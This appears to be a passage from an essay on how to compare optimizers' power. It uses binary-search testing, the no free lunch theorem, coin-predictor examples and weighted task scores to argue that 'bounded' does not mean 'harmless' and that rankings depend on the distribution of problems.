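Unlimited computing power would remove the second limit but not the other two. Better reasoning can still help an optimizer choose its tests. Testing the million compounds one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. If the chemist can mix compounds and the mixture works whenever it contains the right one, repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates together finds it in 20 tests. An optimizer that thought of mixing would cut the number of tests by a factor of about 25,000 without breaking any limit. More reasoning would not help after that, because 20 tests is the minimum.

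None of these limits is set at the level of human ability. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of ignoring this "bounded, therefore harmless". He points out that a fireproof suit will not protect anyone from a supernova, even though a supernova is not infinitely hot.

### What "more powerful in general" can mean

No optimizer outperforms another on average when all possible problems are weighted equally, so a claim that one is more powerful than another needs to specify a distribution of problems, a budget and a performance measure. One optimizer is then more powerful if its expected performance over that distribution is higher.

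The ranking can depend heavily on the distribution. In the table of coin predictors, the fixed guess of 0.73 beats Laplace's rule by about four bits on the coin it was built for, but does about 1,400 bits worse on a coin with 7 per cent heads. In a mix of the two kinds of coin, the fixed guess is better overall only if the second kind makes up less than about 0.3 per cent of the total.

Similarly, suppose an AI scores 90 at programming and 20 at housework, while a person scores 50 at both. The AI has the higher average if programming counts for more than three-sevenths of the total. Goldfeder and colleagues face the same choice of weights, because their definition covers only tasks with "utility", which they leave undefined.

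If one optimizer is better on every problem in a set, it has the better average however the problems are weighted. LeCun makes a claim of this kind when he predicts that machines will surpass humans wherever humans are intelligent. The no free lunch theorem would contradict his prediction only if that set of problems were closed under permutation. A set that contains chess but not every random reshuffling of its outcomes does not meet that condition.
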